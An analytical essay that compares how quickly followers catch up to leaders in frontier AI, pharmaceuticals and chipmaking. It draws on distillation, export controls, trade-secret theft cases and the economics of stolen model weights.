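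The law does less to keep followers off the market in AI than in pharmaceuticals. The main legal obstacle for Chinese developers is the American restriction on chips, which affects what they can build rather than what they can sell. China requires developers to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public there, but anyone abroad can download an open-weight model as soon as it is released. No AI company has a patent that keeps rivals from selling reasoning models.

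Rules on distillation are weaker than a drug patent. Anthropic accuses the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, but its practical remedy is to close accounts, which resellers replace. A general ban on distillation would also restrict ordinary research. LawAI notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

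### Different followers lack different things

For an American company with plenty of chips, the scarcest input is probably unpublished know-how. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Papers and public models don't seem to have been enough for xAI to close the gap in scores, although it released its model a month earlier and may have had different priorities.

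Large Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have money, engineers and data from their own products. They mainly lack advanced chips. Independent laboratories such as Moonshot and MiniMax are also short of chips, and they have less capital and less data of their own. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access to American models would hurt the independent laboratories most, but only until Chinese suppliers started producing the training data they need.

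A university or a small company can afford to build a capable reasoning model by distilling another model into an open-weight base model. But if it wants a better base model than it can download, it has to train one itself, which cost even DeepSeek, with its efficient methods, millions of dollars.

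## How much does theft shorten the lag?

Theft removes only the part of a lag that comes from not knowing something. A drug company that stole a rival's files would still need the right to sell a copy, and a chip maker would still need a working factory. An AI company's stolen files would include the trained model, which is the finished product.

### Drugs

Stolen files would help a copier of a small-molecule drug very little, because the patent already discloses the structure. Mylan had a working copy of Eliquis almost nine years before the first American generic is due, and Bristol-Myers Squibb's laboratory records could not shorten that wait.

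Stolen files would be worth more while a drug is still in development. A rival that saw unpublished trial results could abandon a failing target or start early on a promising one, but it would still have to spend years testing its own molecule in patients.

Theft helps more with biological drugs because their makers keep the manufacturing process secret. In 2021, Racho Jordanov and Rose Lin, the founders of the Taiwanese start-up JHL Biotech, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets from the American company Genentech. The secrets were about the cystic fibrosis drug Pulmozyme and the cancer drugs Rituxan, Herceptin and Avastin, according to Big Molecule Watch's *JHL Biotech Co-Founders Convicted in Genentech Trade Secret Theft* (2021).

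*Former CEO And COO Of JHL Biotech convicted of conspiracy* (2021), by the IRS, which helped investigate the case, reports that the founders admitted JHL's employees used Genentech documents to write 90 to 100 of the operating procedures it needed to get its factory certified in Taiwan. They also admitted that a senior Genentech scientist secretly ran JHL's formulation work and answered its scientists' questions while still working for Genentech. When JHL built a factory in Wuhan, they admitted, it used Genentech's documents on moving a process between sites.

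JHL Biotech's founders admitted that the documents had sped up development, reduced costs and spared the company some experiments, but the summary gives no figure for the time saved. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former CEO and COO of JHL Biotech Charged with Conspiracy*, the earlier indictment alleged a scheme that began as early as 2008 and involved thousands of documents. The founders' admissions cover only 2011 to 2019, and they said that JHL used only some of what its employees had brought.

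JHL gained money as well as know-how, as the French company Sanofi agreed to invest about $101 million after the founders concealed where JHL's technology came from. In March 2022, a court sentenced Jordanov and Lin to a year and a day in prison each, Taiwan News reported. JHL, by then called Eden Biologics, had one product in clinical trials, for osteoporosis associated with cancer, according to BioSpace's *JHL's Judas Kiss*. None of the four Genentech drugs treats that condition. Ten years after its founding, the company apparently had little to show for the theft, though the criminal investigation may be much of the reason.

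### TSMC and SMIC

SMIC has twice paid TSMC, a larger rival, over trade secrets. In its first lawsuit, TSMC (2003) alleged that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and improperly obtained TSMC's trade secrets. Under the settlement that TSMC (2005) announced, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company could use the other's patents until the end of 2010.

TSMC sued again in 2006, claiming that SMIC had broken the agreement. According to CourtroomCast's *TSMC v. SMIC*, TSMC accused SMIC of using the secrets in its 0.13-micron and smaller processes, and of copying documents so closely that it reproduced their typing errors. The jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims.

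TSMC wanted more than $1 billion, but the companies settled before the jury decided on damages. SMIC agreed to pay $200 million in addition to the $135 million it had already paid, according to TSMC (2009). It also gave TSMC about 8 percent of its shares, according to SMIC's statement on Design & Reuse, *SMIC Settles All Pending Lawsuits with TSMC*. A stock trader valued the shares and accompanying warrants at about $90 million, according to *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*, on the website of China's patent office (CNIPA). At that valuation, SMIC paid roughly $425 million in total.

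The jury's verdict is strong evidence that SMIC used TSMC's secrets, but because the companies settled, no court had to decide how much time or money the secrets had saved. SMIC was still four years behind TSMC at both 28nm and 14nm, though it might have been further behind without them.

A close copy can also arrive years after the original. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that people describe SMIC's N+2 process as a close copy of TSMC's N7, which was five years old when N+2 appeared in a phone. The resemblance doesn't prove theft, since engineers can learn a lot by taking a chip apart.

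### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

The Korean cases about CXMT show more clearly what a thief still has to do. They concern Samsung's "process recipe plan" for 18nm DRAM, which lists about 600 manufacturing steps with the equipment and conditions for each. Prosecutors say Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) on the technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*.

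Courts have convicted at least two former Samsung employees. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China* reports that Kim, who led CXMT's first development division, received six years and four months in prison in April 2026 for leaking 18nm process data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that in October the Seoul High Court upheld the conviction of Jeon, who had managed CXMT's equipment investment, but cut his sentence from seven years to five.

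Other parts remain allegations. Investigators say an engineer called Park brought the recipe to CXMT in 12 pages of handwritten notes, but Park has disappeared. The head of CXMT's second development division and several team leaders are still on trial. The verdicts don't apply to CXMT itself, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment in April, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*.

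A case against the company that receives stolen files can fail even when the theft is undisputed. *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes one example. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC admitted stealing Micron's DRAM secrets and paid a $60 million fine, but a court acquitted its partner in the project, the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua.

Jeon's testimony suggests that the recipe helped CXMT a great deal. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT*, he told the court that CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was far from complete. After Park joined, CXMT quickly produced a 615-step version and barely changed the order of the steps afterwards. In 2018, CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to install all the equipment for its target capacity at once. Jeon said no company would do that unless it was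 certain the recipe worked.

Jeon denied everything until his appeal, and the court then counted his testimony in another CXMT case in his favour, so he had a reason to be forthcoming. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know the recipe was stolen, and argue that former Samsung engineers had pooled their experience and memories. Pooled knowledge could explain some of the speed, but investigators also found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a server.

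CXMT still took far longer than it had allegedly planned. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes a plan to obtain the recipe by September 2016, finish research by July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. CXMT began mass-producing DRAM in 2019 and 18nm chips only in 2023, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

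The public evidence doesn't establish which generations of CXMT's chips the leak affected. If the recipe was useful only for the 18nm chips, CXMT took about seven years to turn it into a product. If it also contributed to the 2019 chips, as the timing of the equipment order suggests, CXMT took about three years. According to iXBT, experienced manufacturers usually take three to five years to develop a new DRAM process and reach an acceptable yield, and newcomers take longer.

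The recipe listed process steps, but CXMT also needed a memory cell design, masks and rules for laying out the circuit. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, trace the cell design to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, and its leaders have claimed to hold 2.8 terabytes of the company's technical documents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a Qimonda veteran who could tell its engineers which design choices to keep and how to get a laboratory cell into volume production.

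CXMT also had to adapt the process to its own factory, which prosecutors say took continual modification and testing. It needed investors who could tolerate years of losses, and even after its first annual profit in 2025, it had an accumulated deficit of 36.65 billion yuan. The equipment order alone cost almost as much as Samsung had spent developing the technology, so getting the technology for free would have saved CXMT only part of its costs.

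The recipe also did not make CXMT as good as Samsung at later generations. In early tests, samples of its DDR5 memory were reportedly unstable at around 60°C and below freezing. CXMT had to change the design and make new masks, which delayed volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 still cost over 30 percent more per bit to make than the leaders' in early 2026.

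In another case, prosecutors allege that Chengdu Gaozhen, a Chinese company founded by a former Samsung executive, used Samsung's technology to develop chips in 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China*. The saving would be two and a half to three and a half years. But the trial was still going on in September 2025, and the comparison is with a typical project. The company had also hired many Korean specialists, who would have made it faster than a typical newcomer even without stolen files.

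In the CXMT case, prosecutors estimate from changes in market share that the theft cost Samsung about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. But CXMT's state funding and lawful hiring also helped it gain customers, so the theft can't account for all of that loss.

### A stolen AI model

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A company that obtained them and had enough suitable chips could run the model almost immediately. It wouldn't have to wait for regulatory approval or spend years raising manufacturing yields, because a copy of the file works as well as the original.

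Running one copy of a model takes relatively little hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy needs at least nine chips, plus some memory for the text it is processing. But one copy can serve only a limited number of people, so a company with millions of customers needs far more chips.

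Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of developing it but not the cost of running it. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion developing a model and $2 billion running it for customers. A thief that wanted to serve as many customers would save the $1 billion but still have to spend the $2 billion, or more if its chips were less efficient. A government that wanted the model only for its own analysts would need far fewer chips and could get most of the benefit immediately.

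The weights also don't show how to train the next model. They don't record which problems the model practised on, how its developers checked the answers, or which experiments failed. A thief with only the weights would have to work out the method by experiment or get it from someone who knew it.

Still, a thief would get more than a customer who distils a model through paid access. The thief could read the model's full reasoning, generate as many examples as its chips allowed and train the model further, and the leader could not cut off its access by closing an account. The thief could also use the model to write code for its own research. How much these advantages would help is uncertain, but they are the main reason to expect some of the gain to last.

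A finished model quickly loses its value for catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was a month behind the leaders when it came out in July 2024, but a company that downloaded it and did nothing else would have been seven months behind by January 2025.

### One jump or a lasting gain

Suppose a leader releases a new model every four months and a follower normally matches each one six months later. The follower steals model A's weights one month after its release. In the last column, it also obtains the training methods, which cut its lag on later models to four months.

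| Leader's model | Leader's release | Follower without theft | Follower with A's weights | Follower with weights and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | July | February | February |
| B | May | November | November | September |
| C | September | March | March | January |

If the follower steals only the weights of A, it gets A five months earlier than it otherwise would and matches the leader for three months, until the leader releases B. It gets B and C no sooner than it would have without the theft. If it steals the methods, it gets every later model two months earlier, though that advantage would also shrink if the leader changed its methods.

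The column for the weights alone assumes that the follower learns nothing from A. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* allows for a follower that builds on what it has stolen. In Gan's example of a follower six months behind, borrowing closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. If theft reduced the gap to zero, the follower would have nothing left to borrow and would start to fall behind again. After *t* months, the gap would be

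6 × (1 − *e*^(−0.133*t*)) months

That gives a gap of 3.3 months after half a year and 4.8 months after a year. If stolen methods instead raised the follower's own research from 20 to 40 percent of the leader's progress, the gap would settle permanently at 4.5 months. Gan's inputs are only illustrative, but they show why a theft of methods can matter more in the long run than a theft of weights.

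How much a theft helps also depends on when it happens. The median record on Epoch's index lasted about seven weeks, so a thief that took the best public model would usually soon be behind again. Stealing an unreleased model would give the thief more time. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, so stealing it early could have gained a thief another six weeks.

A stolen model would be most valuable if the leader had stopped developing new ones. If the leader in the table paused after A for safety tests, B would not come out in May. The leader would lose its whole head start in February, and the follower would stay level until the pause ended. To get ahead, the follower would have to develop something better than A, and it couldn't learn how from the weights alone.

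## Does frontier AI resemble drugs or chips more closely?

The answer depends on which AI followers we consider. The leading American companies race one another much like drug firms developing drugs in the same class. Chinese developers are more like SMIC, because export controls keep both from buying the best hardware. Nothing in AI resembles the fourteen-year wait for a generic drug, although cheap open-weight models may hold down prices as generics do.

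### The lags on a common scale

A six-month lag matters more in AI than in pharmaceuticals. Dividing each lag by the length of a product generation, or for drugs by the time on sale before generics arrive, makes the lags easier to compare.

For drugs, the table uses the average time from launch to first generic, which is 14.1 years. A DRAM generation lasted about three years. TSMC went from 28nm in 2011 to 5nm in 2020 in three steps, which also averaged three years each. In AI, the median record on Epoch's index lasted about seven weeks.

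| Follower | Lag | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second drug in a class, 2005–11 | 2.3 years | 14.1 years | 0.16 |
| Samsung, first working 64K chip | 4 years | 3 years | 1.3 |
| Samsung, first working 4M chip | 0.5 years | 3 years | 0.17 |
| SMIC at 14nm | 4 years | 3 years | 1.3 |
| SMIC's N+3 | 5 years | 3 years | 1.7 |
| SMIC at 5nm | Over 6 years so far | 3 years | Over 2 |
| Chinese AI models, low estimate | 4 months | 1.6 months | 2.5 |
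| Chinese AI models, high estimate | 8 months | 1.6 months | 5.0 |

Only Samsung's 4M chip was as close to the leader in calendar time as Chinese AI models are, but the Chinese models are the furthest behind on the common scale.

Counting records gives a similar result. In data from Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 was one record behind the leaders when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K2.5 was four behind a year later, DeepSeek V4 Pro was seven behind in April 2026, and Kimi K3 was three behind in July. Part of the increase since R1 comes from the leaders setting records more often. They set six between mid-November 2025 and early June 2026, so a follower would have fallen more records behind even if its lag in months had stayed the same.

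The ranking depends heavily on what counts as a generation, and some new records are only tiny improvements. If only a change of leading company counts, companies held the lead for an average of 3.4 months at a time between February 2024 and June 2026, so a six-month lag is 1.8 generations. If a generation is the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the same lag is 0.2 generations, close to Samsung's result at 4M. SMIC's result also depends on the generation length used. TSMC took two years to get from 7nm to 5nm, and dividing by two years instead of three raises the figure for N+3 to 2.5.

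Being a generation late also does more harm in some industries than in others. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that a chip maker that misses one generation can lose customers for years. AI customers can switch models much faster, as MiniMax did with Claude. A developer three records behind can still find plenty of buyers if its model is cheap.

For a government considering a pause, the length of the lag in months matters more than the number of records it spans. Gan treats the follower as a separate source of catastrophic risk, because it keeps working at full speed with its own safety practices while the leader slows down. A six-month lag gives the government six months, whether the leaders would normally have released one model in that time or four.

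### Removing one obstacle at a time

A more useful comparison is how the lag in each industry would change if one obstacle disappeared and the others stayed. The answers in this table are judgments based on the cases, not measurements.

| Without this obstacle | Drugs | Chips | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Generics arrive many years sooner; second drugs may not | SMIC's lag slowly shrinks | Chinese developers' lag shrinks, probably within a year or two |
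| Capital | Little change for generics; more firms develop follow-on drugs | More followers survive, but most still trail | More companies get close to the leaders |
| Tacit knowledge | Biosimilars get cheaper, but the law still delays them | Large cut for firms that can buy the machines | Some cut, mainly for companies with plenty of chips |

Regulation has by far its largest effect on generics. A generic takes three to five years to develop, so without patents and exclusivity, most copies could probably arrive within about five years of the original. The effect on second drugs is harder to predict, because the first drug has to go through trials too. If regulators dropped the trials, both drugs would come out sooner, and the gap between them could shrink or grow. Rules more clearly delay a follower when they apply only to it. For example, toripalimab was approved in the United States five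 years after it was approved in China, partly because the FDA wanted evidence relevant to American patients.

Export controls are the rules that matter most for Chinese followers in both chips and AI. If they ended, SMIC could order EUV machines but would have to learn to use them at a good yield. It was about four years behind TSMC before the controls, so it would be unlikely to catch up quickly. A Chinese AI developer could use Nvidia's best chips much sooner, because it already runs similar ones. The lag in AI should therefore respond faster than SMIC's, whether the controls are tightened or loosened.

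Capital is a hurdle in both chips and AI, but an AI follower can more easily rent what it needs. *Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, puts the retail value of the 350,000 Nvidia chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 at about $10 billion. ICLE puts the cost of an advanced chip factory at a comparable $10–20 billion. But a factory has few other uses if its product fails, whereas Meta could use the same chips for another model or rent them out. A smaller AI developer can also rent a few hundred chips for the weeks it needs them, while a company can't become a chip manufacturer by renting a factory for a few weeks.

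Money doesn't remove the lag in chips or AI, as Intel found with its 10nm process and xAI with Grok 4. Azoulay and colleagues note that in protein-structure prediction, which needs less computing than language models, university researchers soon followed DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 with their own model, RoseTTAFold. The training data were mostly public, and an academic laboratory could obtain the computing power. RoseTTAFold didn't necessarily match AlphaFold 2, but its quick arrival supports the view that a lack of computing power and data is what keeps universities away from the frontier in language models.

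Tacit knowledge matters in AI as well. Azoulay and colleagues describe training a model as partly a craft. Experienced developers have an intuition for which design, data and settings to try, and much of it isn't in textbooks. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. The science behind it was widely known, but for years the technique spread only as fast as its pioneers could train others in person.

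The know-how for building reasoning models spread faster than that. One likely reason is that developers can test their ideas quickly. DeepSeek's final reinforcement learning took less than twelve days, and a program could check the model's answers during training. A chip engineer may have to wait for a wafer to pass through hundreds of steps before learning whether a change helped. AI developers have also published much more of what they've learned than chip makers have. Perfect know-how would help a Chinese developer, but it wouldn't supply the chips for a larger training run.

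### The case for chips

Some academics support the chip comparison, but they usually compare the structure of the two industries rather than their lags. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey led from Tsinghua University, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) describe how chip companies once did everything from design to sales. TSMC separated manufacturing from design in 1987. Companies such as Nvidia then designed chips without owning factories, and ARM sold designs without making chips. Lin and colleagues see signs that AI is splitting into layers similarly. They think the split may take a decade instead of forty years, and that only a few developers of general-purpose models will survive.

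Lin and colleagues' comparison is weak where it treats Nvidia as the present-day counterpart of the old integrated chip makers, because their own history uses Nvidia as an example of a firm that designs chips without owning factories. The work of producing AI is already fairly divided among companies. TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia designs them, cloud companies run them, and developers such as OpenAI train the models.

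Other writers reach a similar conclusion by looking at the cost of entry. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that even famous researchers with billions of dollars struggle to compete with the largest companies, because they need huge amounts of computing power, access to data and a tolerance for prolonged losses. *capital and industry*, an essay on investing in AI companies, argues that the contenders in general-purpose models are already set.

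The record so far supports this for the very best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set all 17 records on Epoch's index between February 2024 and June 2026. But newcomers to AI have got close to the leaders, while no new chip maker has come within nine months of TSMC. In July 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, which scored 150.2 on the index, a level GPT-5 Pro had passed nine months earlier.

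Lin and colleagues identify the main weakness of the analogy themselves. A rival can't work out how to manufacture a processor by watching what it does, but a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. They describe three ways of tying the file to hardware:

- Encrypt the weights so that only an approved chip can decrypt them while the model runs.
- Use tiny physical differences between chips as fingerprints, so that the model gives correct answers only on the right chip.
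- Build the weights permanently into the chip, as the company Taalas does. Its chip produces about 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a standard AI processor.

All three could make theft harder, but they would do less to stop ordinary imitation. A follower that trains its own model doesn't need the leader's weights, and it could still distil a model built into a chip from its answers. Permanent weights also can't be updated, which is a serious drawback when the median record lasts seven weeks.

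The size of the lag is another objection. If a shortage of hardware held back Chinese AI developers as much as it holds back SMIC, one might expect them to be years behind as well. Both face the same kind of obstacle, but AI developers can get around more of it. They can combine many weaker chips, use more efficient methods, or rent computing power abroad over the internet. SMIC can make up for its lack of EUV machines with extra patterning steps, but it can't borrow one in another country.

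### The case for drugs

The race between drugs in the same class is a better comparison for the leading AI companies. These companies draw on much the same ideas and all have money and computing power, so they tend to finish similar projects at about the same time. OpenAI's quick returns to the lead fit this pattern, since each new model must have been well into development when a rival's came out.

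Azoulay and colleagues use drug classes to argue that protecting one product doesn't keep rivals from reaching the same goal by another route. Drug firms protect their discoveries with patents and trade secrets, yet several firms often succeed with different drugs in the same class. The argument fits reasoning models well, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and DeepSeek still matched its scores.

If Chinese developers were equal competitors, however, one of them would probably have taken the lead at some point. The lead on Epoch's index changed hands nine times in just over two years, always between American companies. In pharmaceuticals, luck partly determines which drug comes first, and nearly a third of recent follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the drug that beat them to market. But a steady disadvantage, such as a shortage of chips, explains the Chinese lag in AI better than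 bad luck does.

AI followers can also learn from the leader's finished product by training directly on its answers. Drug firms can't do this, because a competitor's successful trial makes investors more confident in a second drug but doesn't supply the evidence a regulator needs for a different molecule. However, a second drug may share the market with the first for a decade, while a second AI model may be out of date within months.

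Investors and software writers more often compare open-weight models with generics. *white label ai*, a venture investor's essay, argues that companies in both industries spend heavily on development and then face cheap copies, after two decades in pharmaceuticals and within weeks in AI. It says DeepSeek V3 has the "same capability" as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and costs $0.14 per million tokens, compared with $1.75 for GPT-5.2.

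DeepSeek's open-weight models are cheaper than GPT-5.2 but less capable. GPT-5.2 scores 153.3 on Epoch's index, compared with 133.1 for the original DeepSeek-V3 and 146.5 for V3.2. At the leaders' recent pace of 14 points a year, the original V3 is about seventeen months behind GPT-5.2 and V3.2 is about six months behind. Unlike a generic, which has to deliver the same drug in almost the same amount, an open-weight model only has to be good enough for the customer's task.

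The comparison works better for prices. *Open weights are quietly closing up* argues that if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold, many customers would move to open-weight models, especially for easier tasks. Others would stay for the extra quality or for contracts that guarantee confidentiality. Original drugs lose customers faster because pharmacists can usually substitute a generic automatically. Insulin is a closer match. Azoulay and colleagues note that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate that market more than two decades after their formulation patents expired.

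### Films, trading firms and complementary assets

Some writers reject both industries as comparisons. *This is why we can't have nice things* compares a leading model to a big-budget film, which is expensive to make, earns most of its money soon after release and then sells at a discount. The comparison captures how quickly models lose value, but a hit film does little to help a studio make the next one, whereas an AI company can reuse its data, methods and computing power. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records on Epoch's index, which would be surprising if each release's success were independent of earlier ones.

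*The Intelligence Consolidation* prefers to compare AI laboratories with proprietary trading firms, which invest their own money. Both hire from a similar pool of people. The few large trading firms differ because they specialise in different kinds of assets, and some AI models have specialities too. Kimi K3, for example, is much better at short coding problems than at very hard mathematics. But imitation should be easier in AI, because a rival can question a model thousands of times and train on the answers, whereas trading firms don't sell their strategies.

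Azoulay and colleagues argue that AI is a "normal" industry and that the important question is who controls the complementary assets. They list six: computing power, the ability to run models for many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback that improves the model. They expect secrecy to fail eventually, as skilled people change jobs and information leaks. They still expect large companies to dominate because those companies control the complementary assets, and most newcomers would have to build applications on the large companies' models.

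Their main evidence on secrecy is the leak of Meta's Llama model in March 2023. Within a month, developers had produced many modified versions, and by the end of the year, 30 percent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still continued to adopt closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Access to a good model evidently made experiments cheaper but didn't enable the experimenters to compete with the leading developers.

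The prediction has held up only in part. A few companies do hold all the records, and Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also describe computing power, data and talent as essential inputs, though they find fierce competition among the leaders. But newcomers have done more than build applications. By September 2026, Moonshot's best model scored about as well as Google's and higher than Meta's, although Google and Meta own far more of the six assets. Azoulay and colleagues allowed for this, writing that new entrants might gain control if the decisive assets were ones nobody had yet identified.

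Complementary assets may explain profits better than they explain the imitation lag. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that selling model output leaves little room for lasting profit, and that laboratories will earn more by building AI into their customers' operations, so that switching becomes expensive. A company that did this could keep its customers even after losing its technical lead. EMI, by contrast, had a technical lead in CT scanners but lacked the service network to keep the market.

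### What would change the answer

Licensing models before release would make AI more like pharmaceuticals, but the effect on the lag would depend on who needed a licence. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and a Chinese developer matches it in July. If only the American model needs a six-month review, both come out in July and the lag between releases disappears, even though the American developer had the capability first. If both models need the review, the lag between releases is still six months.

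A licensing review would also keep the leader's best model hidden from rivals for longer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to slow down but can't see one another's unreleased systems. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement. Licensing could therefore undermine such an agreement unless inspectors could also check unreleased models.

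The cost of a licence would matter as much as the delay. *comparing ai labs and pharmaceutical companies*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that quality and safety measures account for roughly 50 to 90 percent of drug development costs. If AI licensing were even half as demanding, many small followers would drop out. Azoulay and colleagues also expect strict safety rules to help the leaders, and point out that European privacy law made the market for web services more concentrated. Drug rules would be hard to apply directly to AI, however. As the forum post notes, drug companies declare a product safe only within a certain scope, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

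Tighter chip controls would make AI more like the chip industry. Chinese developers' lag could grow, as SMIC's did at 5nm, if they lost access to rented chips abroad and domestic suppliers couldn't replace them. More efficient methods would offset some of the loss, as they have until now.

Computing power could also become less of an obstacle to imitators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what would happen if pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, stopped producing better models. The frontier would then stop moving while chips kept getting cheaper, so many more companies could reach it. So far, the leaders have kept improving by using new reasoning methods. Since September 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without those methods. The methods also need computing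 power, so the leaders' advantage in chips still matters.

An end to open-weight releases would hurt smaller followers most. Universities and start-ups would lose the models they build on, and customers would lose a cheap alternative. American companies would also suffer. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* observes that Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi when it built Inkling, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' answers in this way. The best Chinese laboratories would be less affected because they train their own base models, though they would have fewer published methods to learn from. AI would then look more like chips, with a few companies close to the frontier and almost nobody just behind them.

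The largest change would come from AI that speeds up its owner's research more than everyone else's. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that ordinary use is unlikely to give the laboratories a growing advantage, because much of the useful data sits on customers' own servers. It also notes that the gap between leading and open-weight models is much smaller than the gap in search data that favoured Google over Microsoft. But it treats a self-improving model as the extreme case, in which having a lead could help a laboratory extend it. The nearest precedent is in logic chips, where a manufacturer applies what it learned from one process to the next.

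Gan's illustrative inputs give an idea of the effect. The follower's own research produces 20 percent as much progress as the leader makes, and borrowing closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. If AI doubled the leader's speed and left the follower's own research unchanged, the gap would settle at

(2 − 0.2) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 13.5 months

of progress at the leader's old speed, up from six. But the leader would now cover that distance in 6.75 months. The follower would be more than twice as far behind in capability, while the backward-looking gap would have grown by only about three weeks.
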